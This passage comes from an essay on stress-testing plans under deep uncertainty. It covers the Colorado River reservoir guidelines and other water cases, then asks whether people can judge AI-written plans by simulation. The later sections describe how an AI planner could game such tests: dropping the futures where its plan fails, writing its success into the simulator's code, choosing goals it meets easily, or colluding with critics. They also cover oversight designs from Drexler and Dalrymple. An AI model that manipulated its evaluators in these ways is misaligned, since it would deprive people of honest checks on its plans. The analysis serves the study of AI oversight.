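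In 2007 the federal government adopted interim guidelines for Lake Powell and Lake Mead because its older criteria gave no specific instructions for when the reservoirs were low. Flows kept declining, and the parties added further agreements in 2014, 2019 and 2024, but storage continued to fall. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the dams, concluded that the 2007 guidelines were "not robust enough" in its final environmental impact statement on the replacement rules, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026).

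The bureau now thinks its earlier projections obscured the danger and contributed to inadequate protection. Its analysts had simulated the reservoirs under a set of possible river flows and reported the percentage in which a lake fell too low. If the real river turns out drier than most of those flows, the reported risk will have been too small. The bureau's view is plausible, but better projections might not have been enough. The parties have managed the drought since 2000 largely by negotiated agreement, so someone would still have had to persuade the states to accept larger cuts.

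### The 2012 basin study

RAND joined the Bureau of Reclamation's Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study, completed in 2012, and introduced robust decision making into the agency's long-term planning. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) identifies the conditions that led to two kinds of failure in simulated futures running to 2060. The upper basin tended to send too little water downstream to satisfy the compact when the river's long-term average flow was below 13.8 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 11.2 million. Lake Mead tended to fall below 1,000 feet under less severe conditions, with a long-term average below 15 million and an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million.

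The second pair of conditions was not extreme, and actual flows soon resembled it. The river averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2021, and by 2025 the 20-year average was 12.7 million. The RAND team also tested packages of conservation, water reuse, desalination and other measures. These made both failures less common but could not prevent them in the driest futures. The study did not commit anyone to carrying out the packages.

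### The draft plans of January 2026

The 2007 guidelines were due to expire in 2026, so the Bureau of Reclamation formally began work on their replacement in June 2023. It published a draft environmental impact statement in January 2026 and described the method in an appendix on decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026). According to the bureau, this was the first time anyone had used the method in an actual decision about the basin that covered so many of the river's uses.

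The analysts simulated each plan in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow, including droughts worse than any on record, with three starting reservoir levels. They simulated every month from January 2027 to December 2060, then fed the results into models of electricity generation, water temperature, dust and smallmouth bass, among other things. They ran more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability across 17 resources.

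They defined robustness as the share of futures in which a plan met a goal, the satisficing measure described earlier. Each goal specified a quantity, a limit, the preferred side of the limit, and how often the quantity had to be on that side. One goal required Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in every month for 34 years, so a plan failed in any future where the lake dropped below that level even once. Specialists helped set the goals for fish, recreation and other resources over three to six meetings per resource.

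The table shows the scores the Bureau of Reclamation published in the draft. The cuts are reductions in deliveries from Lake Mead, including assumed reductions for Mexico.

| Plan | Origin | Largest yearly cut (million acre-feet) | Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Mead stays above 975 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | Practice before 2007 | 0.6 | 20% | 25% |
| Basic Coordination | The bureau | 1.48 | 25% | 58% |
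| Supply Driven | The states' proposals and talks | 2.1 | 24% | 71% or 80% |
| Enhanced Coordination | Tribes and federal agencies | 3.0 | 82% | 75% |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Conservation groups | 4.0 | 87% | 79% |

Supply Driven has two scores for Lake Mead because the analysts tried two ways of dividing the cuts among water users. The plan allowed larger cuts than Basic Coordination but did not protect Lake Powell any better. Lake Powell is upstream of the users who take those cuts, so its level depends more on how much water the operators release from it. Under Supply Driven, they would release 65 percent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. In dry futures, this was much more than they would release under the two most protective plans.

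As in other tests of this kind, the scores are not probabilities. To find when each plan would fail, the analysts used PRIM, the scenario discovery algorithm. They gave it 15 river flow statistics, one at a time to keep the results easy to understand. These included the driest single year and the average of the wettest five years. For each statistic, they set the limit so that about 90 percent of the futures classed as successes really were successes.

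River flow during the driest ten-year period was the best predictor of low water at Lake Powell. The Supply Driven plan would probably let the lake fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over its driest ten years. The driest ten years on record averaged 11.8 million. The bureau concluded that the plan could reasonably be expected to fail unless the future was wetter than the recent past. Readers can check that conclusion against the flow record without treating the bureau's chosen 1,200 futures as a forecast.

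Starting from low reservoirs, both Supply Driven and Basic Coordination would probably fail by 2031 if the first five years averaged 11.3 million acre-feet or less. The five years to 2025 had averaged 11.1 million. This was awkward for the negotiations because Supply Driven was the plan that drew most directly on the seven states' proposals.

River flow dominated these tests. The Bureau of Reclamation considers it the largest source of uncertainty over the next few decades, but demand for water is uncertain too. In the final statement, the bureau tested other assumptions, including demand in the upper basin, future deliveries to Mexico and the 65 percent figure in Supply Driven, in five separate sensitivity analyses. Separate analyses are easier to follow than an ensemble in which everything varies at once, but they can miss failures that occur only when a dry river coincides with unexpectedly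 high demand, as in the earlier example of a growing city.

### The plan the government preferred

The draft named no preferred plan, because the bureau hoped that the states would still agree on one. They did not, and the snowpack that winter was the lowest on record. In spring 2026 the Interior Department cut the year's releases from Lake Powell by about 1.5 million acre-feet and sent the lake extra water from a reservoir upstream. The bureau also wrote a sixth plan and added it to the final statement in July.

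The final tests used 400 futures and focused on the next decade. The table gives the share of futures in which each plan met its goal from 2027 to 2039. It also gives a threshold for average yearly flow from 2027 to 2036, in millions of acre-feet. At or below that threshold, the plan would probably fail at least once in those ten years. The scores are not comparable with those in the draft, which used a different set of futures.

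| Plan | Powell: share of futures | Powell: flow at which it fails | Mead: share of futures | Mead: flow at which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 19.6 | 32% | 14.5 |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 11.9 | 62% | 11.3 |
| Supply Driven | 35% | 12.5 | 69% or 81% | 11.1 or 9.7 |
| Preferred | 58% | 10.1 | 72% | 10.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 9.3 | 74% | 9.7 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 8.1 | 77% | 10.0 |

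The failure flows and the scores do not always rank the plans in the same order. At Lake Powell, Basic Coordination can withstand a slightly drier decade than Supply Driven but succeeds in fewer futures. The two measures cover different periods. A ten-year average also does not reflect the order of wet and dry years, which matters a great deal when a reservoir starts nearly empty.

The government's preferred plan was clearly less robust at Lake Powell than two of its rivals. The bureau defended it by saying that those rivals would impose larger cuts on water users. If the coming decade resembled the driest on record, the preferred plan would protect both lakes about as well as the most protective plans, with average cuts closer to those of the Supply Driven plan. It did worse than the two rivals in drier futures. When the river averaged less than 10 million acre-feet a year, Lake Powell stayed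 above 3,500 feet in 62 percent of months under the preferred plan, compared with 72 percent under Enhanced Coordination and 87 percent under Maximum Operational Flexibility.

Whether the preferred plan is a good choice therefore depends on how seriously people take the possibility of a decade much drier than any yet measured. The bureau judged a failure at Lake Powell "reasonably unlikely" in the next ten years, because the river would have to average 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less, about 15 percent below its driest decade. This argument is weak because, on the bureau's own estimate, the ten years to 2026 will set a new record low of about 11.5 million, which reduces the margin to 12 percent. The bureau also acknowledged that conditions drier than the previous record have kept occurring since 2000, so a planner who relied on the historical record in 2007 would have been wrong.

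A better defence of the plan is that the government can change the rules before a drier decade is over. The framework allows cuts to Arizona, California and Nevada of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, and releases from Lake Powell as low as 5 million. The department expects to issue new operating guidelines every two years. This is the adaptive approach described in the previous section, and it works only if the government uses its authority in time.

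### The decision of August 2026

The Interior Department's record of decision, *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), adopted the preferred plan as a framework for 2027 to 2036. The framework consists of principles, limits and a procedure for writing rules. The specific rules signed the same day cover only 2027 and 2028. Lake Powell and Lake Mead had both reached record lows in the preceding weeks (Interior Department, 2026). Together they held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

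The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) summarises the two-year rules, under which the lower basin loses 1.25 million acre-feet each year. Operators will normally release between 6 and 8.23 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell, choosing an amount that should keep the lake above 3,510 feet. They can release as little as 5 million after consultation. If the bureau projects that Lake Mead will fall below 1,010 feet, the parties must consult about further action. A duty to consult is a weaker safeguard than a trigger for a specified cut, because the parties may spend the warning time arguing.

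The framework leaves most of the operating rules open, so the bureau tested a set of assumed rules that fell within the framework's limits. The 58 percent score applies only to those assumed rules. The department expressly declined to adopt the cuts assumed in the model. Analysts examined the expected rules for 2027 and 2028 separately, but nobody can yet say how robust the whole ten-year plan will be, because officials have not written the rules for its last eight years.

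### What the analysis changed and what law and bargaining decided

The tests influenced the list of plans. A public web tool for designing and testing operating rules played a major part in shaping Maximum Operational Flexibility, and federal wildlife and park officials used it to set goals for Enhanced Coordination. Without that work, the government might have compared only plans that performed poorly in dry futures. The bureau had paid for several earlier studies of the reservoirs, including the one in which Bonham and colleagues tested 463 rules for Lake Mead.

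It is harder to show that the tests determined the final choice. The department's stated reasons were the long drought, the low reservoirs, the weakness of the 2007 guidelines and the states' failure to agree. It mentioned decision making under deep uncertainty only briefly, in its account of the environmental review, but it did rely on the bureau's conclusion that the preferred plan offered robust protection with an acceptable burden on water users. The tests seem to have helped officials rule out weak plans and set wide limits, while law and negotiation settled most of the decisions within those limits.

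The law made some robust plans hard to adopt. Basic Coordination was the only new plan in the draft that the bureau had designed to work without new agreements among water users, and it was among the least robust. Enhanced Coordination would have divided cuts in proportion to use, but existing law generally gives holders of older rights their water first and allows departures from this order only by voluntary agreement. The bureau noted in the draft that nobody has fully tested the limits of its legal authority, because the parties have usually managed the river by consent.

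The size of the first cuts came from bargaining. Arizona, California and Nevada had themselves proposed the figure of 1.25 million acre-feet. Arizona's share, about three fifths of the total, is 760,000 acre-feet a year, 48 percent more than its existing cuts, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). Arizona is in a weak position partly because Congress ranked the water rights of the state's main canal below California's when it authorised the canal in 1968.

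The department had wanted guidelines that would last about 20 years, but the states did not agree, so it settled for the ten-year framework and rules for two years at a time. Burgum had brought all seven governors together more than once to try to reach a deal. The lower basin states wanted mandatory cuts across the whole basin. The upper basin states replied that poor snowpack already forces shortages on their users, and that releases should depend on how much water the river carries.

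Supporters of robust decision making hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan, but on the Colorado River the parties mainly disagreed about who should give up water. All seven states could have accepted that the Supply Driven plan fails below 11.9 million acre-feet and still disagreed about the remedy. A stress test can show how large the cuts must be to protect a reservoir, but not how Arizona and Colorado should share them.

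The Bureau of Reclamation received 18,127 submissions on the draft, of which more than 17,000 were form letters and 785 were unique, according to its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. The submissions did not settle whether the method was sound. The most obvious technical objection is that the pass mark does not distinguish one month at 3,499 feet from ten years there. The bureau partly answered this by also reporting the percentage of months above the limit, along with average cuts and releases.

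### Louisiana's coast

Louisiana has used related methods to decide where to build levees and restore wetlands. The state lost about 1,880 square miles of coastal land after the 1930s and could lose up to 1,750 more over 50 years, according to *Louisiana's Comprehensive Master Plan for a Sustainable Coast* (2012). Its coastal agency had several hundred possible projects and a $50 billion budget. RAND built a flood damage simulator and a planning tool that selected combinations of projects within the budget, so that officials could see how the best selection changed with their priorities and with assumptions about the coast.

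Without new projects, the state expected average flood damage to reach $7.7 billion a year by 2061 under moderate assumptions, and $23.4 billion under less optimistic ones about sea level, sinking land and storms. With the 109 projects it chose, it expected $2.4 billion and $5.5 billion, a reduction of about 70 to 75 percent. This is encouraging evidence of robustness, but it is limited because the planners examined only a few environmental scenarios, rather than the hundreds of futures used on the Colorado River.

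One of the plan's most prominent projects was a channel to carry sediment from the Mississippi River into the Barataria Basin and rebuild wetlands there. Construction began in 2023, but the state cancelled the project in July 2025, citing its expected cost of about $3 billion and the harm to fisheries. Oyster and shrimp fishers had long opposed it because fresh river water would damage their catch. A project that holds up well against rising seas can still fail because its costs grow or the people it harms gain political support.

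### Water for Lima

Lima is a desert city that depends on rivers from the Andes. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had a master plan to invest about $2.7 billion by 2040, but climate projections disagreed even on whether the region would become wetter or drier. *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) tested the plan's projects under a wide range of assumptions about streamflow, demand and whether the utility could complete each project.

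They found that the utility could provide a reliable supply without every project. It could save more than $600 million, about a quarter of the investment, by dropping or postponing the projects it did not need. They recommended starting with investments that were useful in almost any future and leaving others until the utility knew more about demand and the climate. They also advised it to pay more attention to pricing and to reducing demand.

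The Lima case shows that testing for robustness does not always lead planners to build more. However, the saving is an estimate from the simulator and depends on the utility carrying out the cheaper measures. If prices stay low and leaks go unrepaired, the utility may still need some of the postponed projects.

### Hydropower in Africa

Designers of a hydroelectric dam have to choose its size decades before they know how much water the river will carry. The World Bank study *Enhancing the Climate Resilience of Africa's Infrastructure* (Cervigni, Liden and colleagues, 2015) tested plans for power and irrigation in seven African river basins against a range of climate projections.

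If planners ignored climate change and the climate became drier, hydropower revenue would fall by 5 to 60 percent, depending on the basin, and consumers in some places could spend up to three times as much on energy. If it became wetter, the dams would be too small to use the extra water and would forgo additional revenue worth 15 to 130 percent of the original estimate, so building small is also risky. The researchers measured regret in both drier and wetter climates and concluded that planners could reduce it considerably by adjusting their designs. Their results rely on climate projections for regions where river records are often short, so the ranges are more informative than any single figure.

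### Conditions that made these tests possible

Reservoirs are unusually easy to simulate. The water in Lake Powell next month equals the water there now, plus what flows in, minus releases and losses such as evaporation. In symbols,

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ + *I*ₜ − *R*ₜ − *E*ₜ,

where *S* is storage, *I* inflow, *R* releases and *E* losses. Nobody knows the future inflow, but everybody accepts the equation, and flow records at Lees Ferry go back to 1906. Floods and wetlands are harder to model, but they also obey physical laws that researchers can check by measurement. A plan to reform schools or deter an invasion depends mostly on how people will respond, and no comparable equation exists for that. Even on the Colorado River, the analysts could simulate the water much better than they could simulate the states.

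The planners also had goals they could measure. A gauge shows whether Lake Powell is above 3,500 feet, a level that matters because of the height of the dam's intakes. Flood damage can be measured in dollars, and a water utility can count the days when it fails to meet demand. Other goals are harder to express as a numerical limit. The bureau had to meet repeatedly with specialists to define success for some of the river's resources, and people who want a fair or legitimate outcome may never agree on a number for it.

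This preparation took years. The bureau began investing heavily in research on water supply forecasts in 2004, worked with RAND in 2012, and ran six training webinars for interested parties in 2023. The meetings to set performance goals began in May 2024, 20 months before the draft appeared. In 2026, analysts could test a new plan within months because the simulator, the futures and the goals already existed. People who have to judge a plan in a few days can use these methods only if someone has already done most of that work.

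## The case for judging AI-generated plans by stress test

AI systems might shorten that preparation, and they can also write the plan. A city could ask for a 30-year water plan and receive one several hundred pages long that none of its engineers would have thought of or could easily assess.

### Separating planning from evaluation

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can use very capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. His proposal, the open agency model, divides work among separate systems, much as a large institution divides it among its staff. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) describes four roles. Several AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans, advised by AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps,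 on a budget and a schedule. Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler points out that institutions build spacecraft that reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything about them. In comments on his proposal, he adds that people need to understand the plans but not the process that produced them. He would let AI systems exchange messages that nobody can read while they draft plans and test them against predictive models. He thinks a plan of action is intelligible at a basic level because it has to call for concrete actions.

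Choosing a plan is the difficult step, because people who rely on AI advisers will hear competing arguments about what a plan would do and may be unable to tell which are sound. A stress test looks like a way to settle this. Reviewers only have to recognise a failure, such as an empty reservoir or a doubled water bill, and can do so without foreseeing the outcome or following the planner's reasoning.

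### The argument in six premises

The argument for relying on such a test has six premises:

1. Someone can write the plan as rules that a simulator can run.
2. The simulator is not wrong where the plan depends on it.
3. The futures tested include those that would ruin the plan.
4. Nobody has tuned the plan to the tests.
5. The measures of success capture what people care about.
6. The reviewers understand the results.

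If all six hold, people can reject bad plans without predicting what will happen.

Testing a plan "without predicting" means only that the reviewers don't have to predict which drought will come. The simulator still has to be roughly right about how the plan would perform in a particular drought.

Rejecting a plan that fails requires fewer premises than trusting one that passes. Suppose the simulator shows the city running out of water in a drought that everyone considers plausible. If the simulator ran the plan faithfully and predicts the effects of that drought accurately, reviewers have grounds to reject the plan, even if the ensemble left out other droughts or the planner tuned the plan to the tests. But reviewers who treat a pass as evidence of safety need all six premises to hold. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of all six holding would be only about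 53 percent.

Most of the premises depend on how well people build the test and interpret its results. They first need a plan that a simulator can run and a way to measure what matters.

### Plans that a simulator cannot run

To run a plan, an analyst has to express it as a rule π that turns what the planner can observe at time *t* into an action. The simulator *f* then calculates what happens next:

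*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ) and *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *w*ₜ),

where *o* is the observation, *a* the action, *s* the state of the system and *w* the outside conditions in the chosen future. Everything the plan does has to be in π, and everything it relies on has to be in *f*. An instruction to start designing a reservoir if fewer than 6 percent of residents have replaced their lawns after two years is easy to write this way. An instruction to win residents over to using less water is not.

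Analysts can represent a persuasion campaign as a number, such as the share of residents who respond, and vary it. They might then report that the plan works only if at least 20 percent respond, which is useful to know. But they would get the same result for an honest campaign and a deceptive one with the same response rate.

Stress tests can also miss problems with plans that depend on an invention. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax with a subsidy by representing new technology as a falling cost. If an AI system's water plan relies on a filter that nobody has invented, analysts can vary the filter's price and the year it becomes available, but they cannot simulate a chemical that it might leak into the water.

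Other people's responses to a plan are even harder to test. A normal test runs every plan against the same futures, which doesn't work when a plan changes what others do. If a city announces that it will buy water from farmers upstream, the farmers may raise their prices and a neighbouring city may outbid it. Analysts can add rules to the simulator for how the farmers and the neighbour respond, but a rival looking for the plan's weakest point may not follow those rules. Analysts can also search for responses that would ruin the plan, but only among those they have thought to include.

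Plans written by people can be just as incomplete. The Colorado River framework, for example, leaves the rules for its later years unwritten. An AI-generated plan could leave the same gap by having the AI system decide what to do as conditions change. Analysts could then test the system itself by having it make every decision in the simulator. In a test as large as the one for the Colorado River draft, with 1,200 futures of 408 months each, it would make 489,600 monthly decisions. The results would apply only to the version tested, so a city that replaced the system with a newer one would have to repeat the test.

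David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, proposes a stricter solution in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. He would keep a very capable AI system in a sealed computing environment and take out only a much smaller program that performs one bounded task for a limited time. Analysts can run a fixed program like this, so it satisfies the first premise. Public policy reviewers could likewise refuse any plan whose author cannot turn it into rules.

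They would lose some good plans. A plan for peace talks, for instance, may be good because it leaves the negotiators free to improvise. The first premise is reasonable for reservoirs, sea walls and power stations, but doubtful for diplomacy or research. If a plan combines both kinds of work, analysts can test the part they can write down and report how much the rest would have to achieve.

### Harms that nobody measures

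Suppose a city judges water plans by average reliability and the average bill. A plan could meet both goals by cutting off one small district in every drought. Analysts would report a success because they didn't measure what happened in that district. Averages can hide this kind of harm even when nobody is trying to exploit them, as with the Lake Mead plans that kept average shortages low but had severe ones in their worst years.

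An AI system that compares many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose one in 10,000 possible plans gets a very high score by shifting harm onto something the score doesn't measure. An engineer who compares 20 plans has about a 0.2 percent chance of including one. An AI system that compares 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and will recommend it because of its score.

Dalrymple's list includes two ideas that would help. He would show people the simulated consequences of a plan so that they could notice safety requirements they forgot to write down. In the city's case, a map of who lost water in each drought would probably lead someone to ask for a limit on shortages in any one district. He would also penalise plans for making the world diverge from what would have happened if no powerful AI system had acted. In a stress test, analysts could list everything in the simulator that changes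 greatly under the plan compared with doing nothing, whether or not anyone has set a goal for it. That list would include the district's water supply but miss any harm the simulator does not represent.

Manipulation is an especially hard case. One reader told Dalrymple that it seems nearly impossible to specify mass persuasion by AI systems as a harm, because someone would first have to say which arguments mislead people. Dalrymple replied that his approach accepts only a technical argument that a plan meets its requirements. The model would also assume very little about how people behave, which he thinks would steer the search away from plans that work by influencing them. The reader still did not see how to define divergence in a way that rules out propaganda but permits useful actions, since any useful action has countless side effects. A plan that depends on persuasion is therefore doubtful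 under both premises, because analysts can't run the campaign or agree on how to measure the damage it might do.

The people affected may also disagree about what to measure. Dalrymple's ideas led to a research programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) sets out the programme's current aims and treats this disagreement as an open problem. She wants ways for different groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, and for analysts to combine the groups' preferences when they know them only partly.

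### Who should control each part of the test

An AI system that writes the plan could also frame the decision, since it may know more about the subject than anyone else involved. But it could then influence the result through any of the four parts of XLRM. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Part | AI planner | Independent AI critics | People | Risk if the planner controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
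| X: uncertainties | Lists its assumptions | Search for futures that would ruin the plan | Decide which futures are plausible | It omits the futures in which its plan fails |
| L: levers | Proposes plans | Propose rival plans | Decide which actions are allowed | It steers regret through the list of plans, or uses powers nobody meant to grant |
| R: relationships | Supplies its plan as runnable rules | Look for errors in the simulator | Choose the simulator and approve changes | It builds the plan's success into the simulator |
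| M: measures | Points out goals that conflict | Look for harms that have no measure | Set the goals before seeing the plan | It picks goals that its plan easily meets |

A small change to X can hide most of a plan's failures. In the earlier water utility example, the plan failed in 200 of 1,000 futures, and 170 of those failures occurred when river inflow was below 90 percent of normal. If the planner argued that such low flows were unrealistic and removed them, 700 futures would remain, with 30 failures. The failure rate would fall from 20 percent to about 4 percent, and scenario discovery would no longer identify low inflow as the main danger.

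The planner should still be able to suggest futures, because it may identify a danger that others have missed. People need to approve the futures it adds as well as those it removes, since adding one extreme future can make a rival plan lose if plans are compared only by their worst results.

Control of R is probably the most dangerous, because few people read a simulator's code. A planner that favours paying residents to replace their lawns could add one line of code assuming that everyone who accepts the money permanently halves their water use. Every simulated future would then contain the same mistake, however many the analysts ran.

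Controlling M is easier to notice but just as effective. In the earlier comparison of three plans, a planner that could change the goal could have made either the ambitious or the cautious plan look the most reliable.

The division also depends on the critics being independent. Drexler argues that AI systems will find it hard to collude if there are many of them, they have different training and opposing objectives, they can exchange little information, and any one of them can expose the others. He adds that developers have practical reasons to set systems up this way, since competing proposals and varied critics also produce better answers. He argues from elementary game theory and cites no experiments.

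Critics can all miss the same flaw without colluding. If three critics each have an even chance of catching a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, they will all miss it half the time. A city that uses critics from several companies may still get less variety than it expects if those companies train their models on much the same text.

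### AI-assisted problem framing

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how well an AI system can help with the framing. They asked a language model, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, to turn plain descriptions of two invented problems into simulators. The model had to list the parts of each problem, describe it from the viewpoints of two parties, combine those viewpoints and write the program. They checked the first three steps against a list of criteria and tested the finished program. Whenever they found a mistake, they explained it to the model and asked it to try again.

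In one problem, a town profits from activities that pollute a lake. The pollution *X* changes each year as

*X*ₜ₊₁ = *X*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *X*ₜ^*q*/(1 + *X*ₜ^*q*) − *bX*ₜ + εₜ,

where *a* is the town's pollution, ε is natural pollution, *b* is the rate at which the lake cleans itself, and the fraction is pollution that the lake recycles. Above the level at which recycling equals removal, the lake is lost for good. With the study's values of *b* = 0.42 and *q* = 2, that threshold is about 0.54. The town chooses *a* without knowing *b*, *q* or how natural pollution varies.

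In the other problem, a wind-power producer bids against four other companies to supply the next day's electricity, and pays a penalty if it delivers less than it promised. The researchers gave the model either a full or a brief description of this problem. They ran both versions and the lake problem four times each. The table shows the average number of corrections per run.

| Step | Lake | Electricity, full description | Electricity, brief description |
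|---|---|---|---|
| List the parts of the problem | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Describe each party's viewpoint | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine the viewpoints | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

After these corrections, the lake programs closely matched the standard published version, which is encouraging because a first draft took only a few exchanges. But some of the mistakes would have mattered in a real test. In the lake run the researchers describe in detail, the model's first program miscalculated the threshold beyond which the lake is lost and generated natural pollution incorrectly. Pei and colleagues warn that such a program can run without crashing and still give wrong results. They could recognise the errors because they already knew what the program should do, but a city testing a new kind of plan would have no standard version to compare its program with.

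The brief description is closer to what a planner would get from a council meeting. With it, the model's first answers included none of the eight deeply uncertain quantities that the researchers considered important, so an ensemble built from those answers would have left out all eight. In one run, the model later suggested that some quantities might shift over the long term, and the researchers had it remove this because their own description held those quantities constant. That was correct for testing whether the model could reproduce a known problem, but a critic reviewing a real investment in wind power should raise that possibility.

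The model is no longer among the strongest, so newer ones may need fewer corrections. An earlier version of the work, *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty* (Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2025), reported similar results with ChatGPT-5 and slightly worse ones with other models. The lake problem is also a standard exercise, and its published code may have been in the model's training data. The researchers included the electricity problem partly for this reason.

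The study did not stress-test any plan. The researchers fixed the town's pollution and the producer's bids in advance, and neither party responded to the other. *Employing Domain-Informed AI for Energy Planning and Decarbonization under Uncertainty* (Obringer, Matin and Madani, 2026) proposes a narrower role for AI, in which electricity grid planners would use it for information on how climate change will affect renewable power. The AI would help fill in X, while people would still decide on the plan and its goals.

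Neither work is direct evidence for the six-premise argument. Direct evidence would require an experiment in which an AI system writes the plans, other people control the tests, and the researchers know independently which plans are bad. The researchers could then count how many bad plans the reviewers rejected.

### Whether judging a plan takes as much intelligence as writing it

Many people who worry about advanced AI doubt that reviewers could ever do this job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the objection well known in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks people could not check any plan powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. If only an equally intelligent AI can check such a plan, people have to trust that AI instead, so they are no better off.

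The disagreement is partly about how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of its author's disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to this question. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate much work to AI systems. If only some properties are easy to check, the work will be good in those respects and possibly bad in others.

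A stress test makes some properties of a plan easy to check. A council member can see that a simulated city ran out of water, however complicated the plan was. Designing the test is harder, because someone has to think of the future that would ruin the plan and the harm that nobody has measured. Designers who are much less capable than the planner may miss both.

Drexler answers that the critics can be as capable as the planner. People would rely on competition among many critics, so they would not have to trust any single one. This is a good reply if at least one critic finds the flaw and can demonstrate it. A stress test helps with the demonstration, because a critic can point to a specific future and anyone with the simulator can run it. It does not help if the critics disagree about whether the simulator is right.

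Dalrymple accepts that people may never be able to check the plan. He would have them check the model of the world and the safety requirements instead, which he expects to be much simpler than the plan. An AI system would then have to supply a mathematical proof that the plan meets the requirements within the model, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Ammann notes that checking such a proof can take far less work than finding it.

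Suppose a small reservoir receives at least 5 units of water each month and loses at most 1 to evaporation. Under the plan, operators release exactly 4 units when storage is below 60, and at most 10 otherwise. If storage is 60 or more, it can fall no lower than 60 + 5 − 10 − 1 = 54 in a month. If it is between 54 and 60, it cannot fall at all, because 5 − 4 − 1 = 0. A reservoir that starts above 54 therefore never drops below it. This arithmetic covers every possible sequence of inflows within these limits, while an ensemble of 1,000 futures covers only 1,000 of them. Dalrymple draws the same contrast between proof for all cases and success on test cases for software in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

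The proof does not apply if inflow falls to 3 units, and it does not show whether 54 units is enough for the fish. People would still have to judge whether the limits are wide enough, whether the equation is right and whether the requirement covers what they care about. A proof removes the gaps between sampled futures, but most of the six premises remain. Ammann acknowledges that trust then depends on the requirements and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

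Dalrymple put the chance that his approach would work in time at about 30 percent, and he considers the modelling framework the hard part. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has since cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. It gave the rapid progress of AI as the reason. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to planning and scientific modelling later, but she suggests that for models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. A city could then have a valid proof that its plan meets every goal in a model, even if the model describes the city inaccurately.

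## Errors in the simulator and where a trustworthy one would come from

A simulator can be wrong in its numbers or in its structure. Analysts deal with uncertain numbers, such as the rate at which rain soaks into an aquifer, by trying many values. The structure is the set of causes and effects in the simulator, and trying more values does not add a missing mechanism. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that most energy studies that explore uncertainty vary only the input data. Methods for examining structure are less mature.

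### Two models that fit the same past

Suppose the hypothetical city also pumps 20 units of groundwater a year and uses half of it on lawns. The water level in its wells has been steady for 30 years, so the aquifer must be gaining 20 units a year. In Model A, the whole gain comes from rain. In Model B, 16 units come from rain and 4 come from lawn water that seeps past the roots (40 percent of the 10 units used on lawns). Lawn watering has hardly changed in 30 years, so the two models match the record equally well.

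An AI system then proposes that the city pay residents to replace half their lawns and pipe the 5 units saved to new houses. Waste water from these houses would leave the area through the sewers, and pumping would stay at 20 units. In Model A the aquifer remains steady. In Model B the gain from lawns drops to 2 units, so the aquifer loses 2 units a year overall. If the wells can draw on a reserve of 40 units, they run dry after 20 years.

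Analysts who have only Model A could run it with a thousand values for rainfall and never discover this. The aquifer would fall in the dry runs, but by the same amount with or without the lawns, because no equation connects the lawns to the aquifer. Scenario discovery would identify low rainfall as the main danger, and the new plan would look no riskier than the old one.

Analysts can find some of these gaps by taking each lever in the plan and each measure of success, and asking whether the simulator contains a path between them. Where it has none, they can add one of unknown strength. Here they would write the aquifer's yearly gain as

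20 − *k* × (lawn water saved),

where *k* is the share of lawn water that used to reach the aquifer. Over 30 years the wells run dry if 5*k* × 30 is more than 40, so the plan fails if *k* is above about 27 percent. A hydrologist can measure *k*, or at least argue about it. This turns a structural question into one about a number, but only after someone has thought of the link.

A safety margin can cover links that nobody has thought of, if their effects are small. The council could require any plan to leave the aquifer gaining 2 units a year in the simulator, which would have absorbed the loss in Model B. But the council can't tell from Model A whether 2 units is enough. Planners often set margins from a simulator's past errors, and Model A has none here because the missing link never mattered before. Extra water also wouldn't protect against a different kind of surprise, such as contamination.

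### Rival models and the errors they share

A city with both models could run the plan in each and reject it, or at least find out which model was right before building. The difficulty is assembling models that differ in the ways that matter.

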